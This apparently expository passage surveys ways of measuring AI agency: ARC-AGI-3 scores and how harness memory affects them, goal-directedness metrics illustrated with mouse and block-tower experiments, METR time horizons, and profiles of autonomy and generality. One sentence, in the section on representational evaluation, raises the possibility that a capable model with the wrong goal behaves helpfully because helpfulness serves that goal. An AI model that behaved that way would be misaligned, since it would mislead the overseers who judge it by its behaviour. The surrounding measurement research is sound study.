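- Modelling: it has to work out how the game responds, well enough to predict what an action will do.
- Goal-setting: it has to identify which states are worth reaching.
- Planning and execution: it has to find a route to such a state, and change course when something unexpected happens.

This list comes much closer to describing agency than a count of games does. But the name "goal-setting" overstates the third ability, because the foundation's prompt tells a language model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model has to discover what counts as winning, which is hard, but it doesn't choose winning as its goal.

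The designers also tried to make the games different from one another. To reduce near-duplicates, they checked whether one program that solved two games could be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. They avoided words, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would give little advantage.

There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing models through their developers' online services, and 55 fully private games for a competition. The foundation deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and different in kind. It doesn't count public scores as evidence of progress. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves, without responding to anything it observes. A system that does respond to the games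 can get the same score, so you can't tell from the score alone which kind of system earned it. For example, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported 100% on the public games in July 2026 for Tycho, whose harness builds and tests an executable model of each game.

### How the games are scored

The score depends on whether a system finishes and how many actions it takes. If a system completes a level in *a* actions and the human baseline is *h*, its score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

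Later levels have more weight. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the sixth a weight of 6, out of a total of 21. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so unusual speed on early levels can't make up for failing later ones. The overall score is the average of the game scores.

Suppose one system completes the first four of six levels in the same number of actions as the baseline and then gets stuck. It scores 10/21, or 48%. A second system completes all six levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each, so it scores 25%. Someone interested in breadth might prefer the second system, since it can finish the game. The first scores higher because the foundation measures intelligence as efficiency in learning something new.

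The foundation stops a system that takes more than five times the baseline on any level. A system that completed every level but used its whole allowance each time would score 4%. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best score on the semi-private games at the benchmark's release was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 therefore completed at most an eighth of the levels by weight, so slow play alone can't explain its low score.

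The foundation contrasts this with humans, who it says can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Some people can therefore solve each game on first sight, but a typical person wouldn't solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

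### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Scores stayed low for several months after the release. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, although ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder of the two sets of static puzzles. Evidently, a system can be good at inferring a rule from examples it is given without being good at finding the examples itself. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, the highest score at the time according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

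The largest jump came in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the new model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter. With the adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected an efficiency gap between people and AI systems to remain even after the systems learned to finish the games. The scores are therefore probably rising more because models can figure out more games than because they are gradually wasting fewer moves.

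Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the order of the moves it planned. Richens and colleagues' theorem left open whether an agent uses its model of the environment to plan. Astra wrote its model alongside its plan, which is fairly direct evidence that it does, though its notes may not describe everything that determines its moves.

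By late November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't give the harness used for each score. Its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the adapter run, so the November scores shouldn't be compared with 62.7%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) identifies Astra as the version of GPT-6.2 that reached 100%, and reports that users complained of faults. The benchmark can no longer separate the leading systems from each other, but it still separates them from weaker ones such as Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which was added in November and has 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

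### Two harnesses, two systems

Astra's two September scores come from the same model playing the same 55 games. They differ because of the harness, mainly because of what each harness let the model remember. ARC Prize defines the Standard harness as a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the conversation when it gets too long.

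OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though it could still see its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 frames fit, and one level of a public game takes a person around 50 actions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

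Astra's scores at different settings show how much memory mattered. Reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the level of reasoning effort hardly matters. As The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run. Remembering earlier conclusions seems to be a good substitute for working them out again before every move.

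The adapter's two features are general, and OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, so it would be wrong to conclude that the adapter played the games for Astra. Other harnesses can contain human insight into particular games, which then fails to transfer. The foundation's early tests included a harness that researchers at Duke University had built while studying a few of the public games. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, it scored 0.0% either way.

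Zhu and Cai argue that any result belongs to the combination of the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates the task. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, so changing the harness added about 36 points for this model on these games. Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, so the 55-point rise to Astra's 62.7% is the fairer measure of how much the model improved. Many news reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% and so attributed the harness's effect to the model as well. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage did this.

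Both harnesses are reasonable choices. The ARC Prize Foundation wants to compare models under the same conditions, and says that a future system with general intelligence should manage with the minimal interface. But its human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next without writing them down, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with people fairer. The adapter is also closer to what customers use. A common interface may not be entirely neutral between companies, either. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the foundation tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

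For questions about agency, the whole system matters, so the adapter score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do when deployed. But that score isn't a fixed property of the model, because companies can build other systems around it. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third system, PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. There, Astra built a maze solver and a program for predicting the movements of patrolling guards.

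Zhu and Cai note that people call a system "more agentic" when it has a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer task or an environment with more serious consequences. Astra's improvement over Sol comes from a stronger model, and the adapter's effect comes from a richer harness. Neither change made the tasks longer or the consequences more serious.

### What an ARC-AGI-3 score measures

A higher score on ARC-AGI-3 mainly shows faster adaptation, because the system starts each game without knowing the rules and scores higher if it learns them in fewer moves. The score is weaker evidence of breadth. Under Kapoor and colleagues' scheme for matching tests to claims, holding out whole games supports a claim about any task in one domain, and these games share a grid, a small set of controls and a turn-based format. ARC Prize itself says that the benchmark has a narrow scope, with deterministic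 rules and fixed goals, and that Astra's result doesn't show that the system has general intelligence.

It is also uncertain how unfamiliar the games still are. Developers can't see the semi-private games, but they can generate large numbers of similar ones and train on those. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this probably happened with the two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' numerical code for colours in its reasoning, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. For this reason, the foundation designed the new private games to be unlike the public ones. That should help, but training on similar games could still account for some of the jump from 0.5% to 100% in eight months, and the score can't show how much.

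Every system must play without human help to get any score, so the gap between the system with 0.5% and the one with 100% doesn't reflect a difference in independence. The games are also short. People's attempts in the foundation's tests had a median length of 7.4 minutes, so the benchmark can't show whether a system would keep pursuing a goal for days.

### The tests side by side

| Test or system | Environments | Seen before? | One trained system for all? | Human help | What a higher score mainly shows |
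|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General game playing | New games at each contest | No, but the program gets the full rules | Yes | None during play | Adaptation from known rules |
| AlphaZero | 3 board games | Yes | No, one network per game | Rules; a new training run for each game | Skill at each game |
| MuZero | 60 games | Yes | No, one network per game | A new training run for each game | Skill at each game |
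| Gato | 604 tasks | Yes, apart from 4 extra tasks | Yes | Demonstrations | Wider skill |
| SIMA 2 | A range of 3D games | Both kinds | Yes | Instructions | Wider skill; adaptation in unseen games |
| NitroGen | Over 1,000 games in training | Both kinds | Yes, with further training for unseen games | Recordings of human play | Wider skill; faster learning of unseen games |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 benchmarks in 4 domains | Mostly public | Yes, for a given model | Task instructions | Wider skill |
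| ARC-AGI-3 | 55 semi-private games | No, though the format is public | Yes | An instruction to win | Faster adaptation |

The number of environments is a poor predictor of the other columns. Gato has the second-highest number but needs demonstrations, while general game players may face just a few games and receive only the rules.

No row has "more independent pursuit of goals" in its last column, because each test either keeps the amount of help the same for every system it compares or changes it along with everything else. Several of the systems do play without any help. MuZero needed less help than AlphaZero in one respect, because it didn't receive the rules, but the researchers recorded that as a feature of its design, not as part of its score. To measure independence, a test would have to give the same system the same tasks with different amounts of guidance or approval and compare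 its performance.

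## How can agency be measured without counting environments?

Suppose two robot vacuum cleaners pick up the same amount of dust from the same flat in an hour. One bounces off the walls at random, while the other heads for the dirtiest room, steers around a chair placed in its way, and carries on. Most people would call the second cleaner more agentic, although both have succeeded in only one environment. Several measures of agency are based on this intuition and assess how a system behaves in a fixed environment.

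### Agent or device?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Treating a falling stone this way doesn't help, because Newton's laws predict its path better than "it wants to reach the ground" does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a device by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by a goal that it tries to achieve. An observer works out how probable a system's observed behaviour would be under each kind of description, then uses Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, to calculate how probable it is that the system is an agent.

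Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. The possible goals were to reach one of the balloons, with some allowance for mistakes. A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device. When it went straight to a balloon, it was classified as an agent, because its moves were over 900 times more probable under the agent description than under the device description. A triangle that took an inefficient route, using 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, was still classified as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

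Whether a system is classified as an agent or a device depends on which goals the observer considers. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, and Orseau and colleagues point out that a simple reaction explains the turning without any wish to avoid walls. But avoiding walls wasn't on the list of goals, so the observer never compared the two explanations.

The calculation also gives the probability that something is an agent, which is different from its degree of agency. Watching a system for another week might make an observer more confident that it is an agent, but it wouldn't make the system more agentic.

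### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. They define a system as goal-directed towards a particular goal to the extent that we can predict its choices well by supposing that it pursues that goal.

Their simplest example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves left or right. The calculation has four steps:

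1. Write the candidate goal as a utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it.
2. For each level of success that a mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does.
3. From this family of behaviours, choose the one that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats every action as equally likely.

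For a single decision, the behaviours in step 2 give each action a probability proportional to e^(β × utility). The number β represents how strongly the goal guides the choice. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. With n available actions, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[ ln p_β(action) − ln(1/n) ],

where E is the average over what the system actually does. If the system makes several decisions, the score adds up these terms for all of them.

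Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best predictor also gives that move a probability of 0.9, which requires a β of about 2.2. Its average log probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or −0.325. For a predictor that gives each move a probability of 0.5, the average is ln 0.5, or −0.693. The difference is 0.37 nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Other mice would score as follows.

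| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Score (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

As the last two rows show, a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably gets it. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the score reflects how unlikely it is that the system's performance is an accident. They mention that one could make the score negative for a system that does worse than chance. For measuring agency in general, the unsigned version seems reasonable, since avoiding cheese is also a goal.

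### Why breadth does not enter

The calculation involves only one environment, so if the 90% mouse learns to open puzzle boxes, its score for the cheese is still 0.37. A mouse that always finds the cheese in this maze and can do nothing else scores higher than a mouse that finds it 80% of the time and can also solve fifty other mazes. A chess program and a board-game program that play chess identically get the same score for trying to win at chess.

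The score does depend on the number of decisions, however. A mouse that faces ten separate left-or-right choices and gets each one right 90% of the time scores 3.7, more than five times as much as a perfect mouse with one choice. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence, and a larger problem offers more chances to collect evidence. Raw scores from environments of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and adding them up across environments would mean counting environments again. One could instead divide each score by its maximum, which gives the 90% mouse 53% whether it faces one choice or ten.

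Even perfect behaviour gets a low score in an easy environment. MacDermott and colleagues showed this in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to reach the far corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. When they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. In another experiment, they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and tested the best possible behaviour for each target. The score fell as the target grew, because reaching a target is weaker evidence of aiming for it when more ways of behaving would reach it.

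### The score depends on the goal tested

The same mouse, which reaches the cheese 90% of the time, scores 0 if we test it for the goal of ending up on the left, because the cheese is on the left half the time and so the mouse goes left half the time. A mouse that always turns left would score 0.69 for that goal and 0 for reaching the cheese. A mouse's degree of goal-directedness therefore depends on which goal is specified.

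If we don't know a system's goal, we can search a class of possible goals and take the highest score, as MacDermott and colleagues did in CliffWorld with a small neural network. But the class has to be limited, because if goals can refer to the system's own actions, any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for being perfectly directed towards doing exactly what it does. This is why MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. A system might also pursue a goal that nobody thought to include, and its score would then be misleadingly low.

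The score can't always separate means from ends, either. Suppose the mouse can affect whether it gets the cheese only by pressing or not pressing a lever. MacDermott and colleagues proved that in cases like this, a system appears at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate step as towards the final result. Evaluators can therefore find evidence of a goal without waiting for the final result. But a high score for lever-pressing doesn't show that the mouse cares about levers for their own sake.

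*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises several objections. One is that if the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding it, so random wandering looks the same as pursuit. This seems harmless, because any behaviour then scores 0, and 0 means only that there is no evidence. Another objection concerns two mice racing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the paper shows that the calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. This seriously limits the measure's use for systems that deal with people or with one another.

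Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest objection is about how finely to specify a goal. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything edible. If the maze contains only one piece of cheese and no other food, all three goals predict the same moves. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and reflects only how well a formal model fits a system.

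That conclusion seems too strong for many practical purposes. We could put a bowl of seeds closer to the mouse than the cheese and see which it goes for. This would rule out some answers about what the mouse wants, though it wouldn't settle every question. The test requires changing the environment, so variety is useful even though the score doesn't count environments. We can learn more about a mouse's goal from one well-chosen change than from fifty new mazes that contain only cheese. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that looking at how behaviour changes under interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely happened to fit.

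Examining a system's internal states might also help measure its agency. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a capable system with the wrong goal may still behave helpfully, because doing so serves that goal. Helpful behaviour is then weak evidence of the system's goal. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that anyone searching a model's internal states for a goal still has to decide how finely to specify it.

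### Unable, or not trying?

A mouse might find the cheese only 90% of the time for at least two reasons. Its sense of smell might be wrong one time in ten, or it might always smell the cheese correctly but sometimes not try to reach it. MacDermott and colleagues' score is the same in both cases.

Many other measures have this problem. Lassiter and Bent describe a common one for robots and simulated agents that navigate buildings. The score is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route the system took, or zero if it doesn't reach its destination. A robot that travels 20 metres when 10 would have been enough gets 0.5, whether it misread the map or wasn't trying to take the shortest route.

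Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate trying from ability. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full use of its abilities − random performance).

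A score of 1 means the system used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. If the mouse's sense of smell limits it to 90%, it scores (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5), or 1. If it could have found the cheese every time, it scores (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. A weak system that uses its abilities fully is therefore more goal-directed than a strong one that doesn't.

The difficulty is finding out how well a system could have done. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that divide naturally into parts, tested each model on the parts separately, and used the results to predict how well it should do on the whole task. In every task, the models typed commands to handle three, four or five blocks.

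| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower it can from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height | Listing arrangements, evaluating them and choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers despite disturbances | As above, plus building a specified arrangement |
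| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

The measurements were noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height, and a model could take any number of them. When the task was to build two towers, the environment had a 20% chance of replacing an action with a random one and a 20% chance of adding a distracting Wikipedia passage to its reply.

For the information-gathering task, Everitt and colleagues predicted how tall a tower the model should build on average if it measured as carefully as it could. They first asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made errors of the same size on every block and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of the simulated towers was their prediction.

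Suppose, with invented numbers, that random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder averages 17 cm and the model's real towers average 16.5 cm. The model improves on random towers by 1.5 cm and the simulated builder by 2 cm, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. With five blocks, a perfect builder would average 17.5 cm, so a model that averaged 17 cm would score 1 without being perfect.

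### What the block experiment found

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each 30 times on every task at each number of blocks. Most weren't fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results didn't rule out that they had fully used their abilities on the information-gathering and combined tasks.

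The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when building a tower than when its only task was to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Two of its readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm, a difference far smaller than the typical error of about 1 cm. It wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but then built a suboptimal tower without taking them.

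Goal-directedness and performance did not always match. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had very high goal-directedness on it because they did about as well as their separate abilities predicted. The GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models on the larger task, which lowered their goal-directedness scores.

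The larger tasks produced longer conversations, but length doesn't fully explain why the models did worse on them. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on the information-gathering task, but it still did much worse than its abilities predicted.

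The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar in a test of persistence, where the tower fell and the model could either rebuild it or give up, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern there. This is some evidence that goal-directedness is a stable trait of a model and doesn't just depend on the details of one task.

But the method assumes that models use their full ability on the small tasks. If a model doesn't do so when estimating a single height, the method underestimates its ability and overestimates its goal-directedness. A low score might also reflect a competing goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity effectively. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured directedness only towards the goal in the prompt.

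The experiment tested eight models, all now old, without added software and in only one simple environment. Everitt and colleagues would like to measure goal-directedness on hundreds of tasks in tens of domains. This would test whether the trait is as stable as it seems, but succeeding in more domains wouldn't in itself raise a model's score. A model with modest abilities that used them fully would score 1 in every domain, even if it succeeded in hardly any.

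### How long a task can it finish?

A different approach is to measure the length of task that a system can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the system, and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time people needed. What METR calls the system's time horizon is the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which the system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

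Suppose a system completes 90% of tasks that take people six minutes, 50% of those that take an hour and 10% of those that take ten hours. Its 50% time horizon is one hour. On the curve through those three points, its 80% time horizon is only about 14 minutes, so a time horizon means little without the success rate. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works on them, which could be much shorter or longer.

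A set of tasks can't reliably measure time horizons longer than its longest tasks. If those take people eight hours and the system completes most of them, its success rate doesn't fall to 50% at any task length tested. The testers then know that the horizon is longer than eight hours, but any exact figure is an extrapolation.

Time horizons measure the length of the tasks a system can complete, not their variety. A system that can only prepare company accounts could have a horizon of forty hours, while one that can answer short questions on every subject might have a horizon of two minutes. A single system's horizon can also vary by domain, and might be ten hours for programming but six minutes for using unfamiliar websites. A test that mixes the two will give a figure in between, depending on how many tasks of each kind it includes. A single time horizon is therefore most informative when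 reported with a description of the tasks.

Longer tasks often require a system to plan, keep track of its progress and recover from mistakes, so a longer horizon is some evidence of agency. But a system can also extend its horizon just by making fewer mistakes. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and any mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps. If its reliability rises to 99.9%, it can finish about 690 steps with the same chance, without planning any further ahead. Success at a long task may also show little of the long-term planning that Chan and colleagues have in mind. Copying a thousand addresses into a spreadsheet may take a person all day, but hardly any of the steps depend on one another.

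### How much does it need people?

A system might finish a ten-hour task with a person checking its work every five minutes, so independence has to be measured separately from task length. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2024) grades part of independence by the person's role in controlling the system. At the lowest level, the system only supplies information and a person acts on it, as when a satnav tells a driver where to turn. At the next level, the system acts while a person supervises, corrects and assists it. At the highest level, it acts successfully on the physical world without assistance or monitoring.

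Dung calls this efficacy and separates it from autonomy, a system's ability to function without someone else's intervention. By this standard ChatGPT has little autonomy, because it does nothing until someone sends it a prompt, whereas a character in a video game may keep acting without one. Like Russell and Norvig, Dung also requires a highly autonomous system to rely more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in. A system that had complete control of a factory but waited for an instruction before each job would have high efficacy and low autonomy.

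In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) discuss two scales of autonomy, one by Morris and colleagues and one by Mitchell and colleagues. They note that both relate a system's level to how much control a person has over it, but object that both still treat "full autonomy" as something a system could attain by itself.

The people who deploy a system partly determine its place on such a scale. Records of a system in use can show how often its users approve, correct or stop it, but those rates depend on the users as well as the system. A nervous user, for example, may approve every step of a reliable system. If the average time between interventions doubles, the system may have improved, or its users may have begun to trust it more.

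A test that varies only the amount of help avoids this ambiguity. Suppose system G completes 80% of its tasks when a person checks each step and 75% when nobody does, while system H completes 90% with checks and 40% without. H is more capable with help, but G is more independent because it loses only 5 percentage points without it. These results don't measure how much independence the systems' owners allow them, which we also need to know to predict what the systems will do after deployment.

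### Is agency a quantity at all?

All of these measures assume that agency, or at least part of it, is a property that a system has to some degree. Timaite and Castelle reject this assumption. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and to machines, in particular social settings. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They also criticise Chan and colleagues for discussing "increasing agency" without defining agency directly.

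They think researchers should study when people begin to treat an AI system as an agent and hold it accountable. They cite an experiment in which some people regarded a chatbot as agentic after talking to it and others didn't. They also suggest being suspicious of claims about increasingly agentic AI, because people who come to see a system as an agent may blame it for harm and overlook the company that built it.

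This is a good reason to be careful with the word, but I don't think it shows there is nothing to measure. People disagree about whether a room is warm, but a thermometer is still useful. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 90% of the time does so whether or not anyone calls it an agent. Timaite and Castelle do show that a measurement of behaviour can't determine who should be held responsible for it. A company could accept that its system scored 0.37 on some test of goal-directedness and still be entirely responsible for what the system did.

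Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make an objection that is closer to the mathematics. They start from a common definition of agency with four conditions: a system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before judging whether a system meets any of them. They call these choices together a reference frame:

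- Boundary: if a person is feeling the way with a stick, the stick could be part of the person or part of the environment.
- Source of action: whether a causal model contains something that originates its own actions can depend on which variables the observer includes.
- Goal: a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could count as having the goal of setting it to 20°. A rule is needed to exclude such trivial goals.
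- Adaptation: a program that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change in output counts, and fixed if only a change in its rule for responding does.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency must be relative to a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later. The examples in this section support their conclusion. MacDermott and colleagues' score depends on the goal and the variables, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended on whether the system included a minimal harness or one with better memory.

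But something can depend on a frame and still be a quantity. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and both are measurable. Similarly, anyone who tests the 90% mouse for the goal of getting the cheese will calculate 0.37. The comparison isn't perfect, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues don't yet have a mathematical definition of a frame for agency.

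They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems to go further than their argument requires, since they mention that we might prefer the frame that best predicts or explains a system's behaviour. By that standard, describing a working thermostat as keeping a room near a set temperature is better than describing a rock as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock.

### Five dimensions without a total

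Dung offers a way to compare systems without assuming that agency is a single quantity. He describes each system by a profile with five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: the system aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them when something disturbs it. At a higher level, it chooses actions by working out the value of their likely outcomes.
- Autonomy: it can start acting without outside intervention, and relies on what it has learned.
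- Efficacy: its behaviour affects the world without needing someone else to carry it out.
- Planning: it plans over the long term, in Chan and colleagues' sense.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, which on Dung's demanding account involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on its reasons.

Dung's five dimensions don't include breadth, although "many kinds of situation" comes close. That phrase is about a system continuing to pursue a goal as circumstances change, which it could do with a single goal in a single building. A chess program that also learns draughts therefore doesn't necessarily score higher on any of the five dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles, by contrast, include generality.

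Dung says that one system has more agency than another if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on some. This applies dominance to dimensions of agency instead of environments. It doesn't combine the dimensions into a total, so it needs no weights, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked.

Some of those gaps are hard to accept. Dung says that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy but rank high on every other dimension, and that even a bacterium can move and affect its surroundings by itself. Under his rule, we therefore can't conclude that a person with locked-in syndrome has more agency than a bacterium, though almost everyone would want to. To conclude that, we would have to give the dimensions at least rough weights.

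Still, the profile avoids part of the objection that agency is not a quantity, because it doesn't require a single scale or even numbers. We can often tell which of two systems plans further ahead without measuring by how much. Such comparisons are harder for dimensions that combine several traits. Autonomy, for example, covers both starting without a prompt and learning from experience, and one system might be ahead on the first while the other is ahead on the second.

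Dung replies briefly to the view that agency is a social attribution. He sets aside research on when people see AI systems as agents, because superficial features such as physical appearance strongly affect people's judgements. This is reasonable if the question is what a system can do, but it doesn't address Timaite and Castelle's concern about accountability, because even superficial judgements affect who gets blamed.

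The profile also depends on a reference frame. Dung says that language models lack efficacy unless someone augments them, so the same model can have two different profiles depending on whether its tools count as part of the system. Once we specify where the system ends, we can say that a model with control of a web browser has more efficacy than the same model without it, even if we don't know its total agency.

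## Can a system be general without being agentic, or agentic without being general?

Two examples suggest that a system can have either generality or agency without much of the other. A self-driving taxi can take a passenger across a city without a human driver, but it can't summarise a contract. A chatbot without tools can't move any physical object, though it can summarise contracts, poems and physics papers. How far the two properties diverge depends on how one grades them, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four systems on both.

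### Four profiles

Each scale runs from 0 to 5.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo (2016), ChatGPT-3.5 (2022) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) are older systems. Their levels are two researchers' judgements, not measurements.

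In three of the six pairs, one system is at least as high as the other on every scale and higher on at least one. Waymo is above AlphaGo on all four scales. Sonnet is above AlphaGo on everything except autonomy, where they are equal, and above ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality, where they are also equal. In the other three pairs, each system is higher than the other on at least one scale, so neither ranks above the other overall. Waymo is less general than ChatGPT-3.5 but higher on the other three scales. Waymo is also less general than Sonnet, but it is more autonomous, has higher efficacy, and is equal on goal complexity. AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 and lower on the other three scales.

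If we leave out generality, Waymo dominates the other three systems, and the only unranked pair is AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5. So Waymo is more agentic than Sonnet if generality isn't part of agency, but if it is, we can't rank the two without deciding how much each scale counts.

Sonnet is more agentic than ChatGPT-3.5, and it was probably also more general, since its tools let it operate a computer, which ChatGPT-3.5 couldn't do at all. Both can still be at level 3 for generality because the scale is coarse. Level 3 means that a system succeeds in several different task domains, while level 4 means that it succeeds in most areas of human cognitive work.

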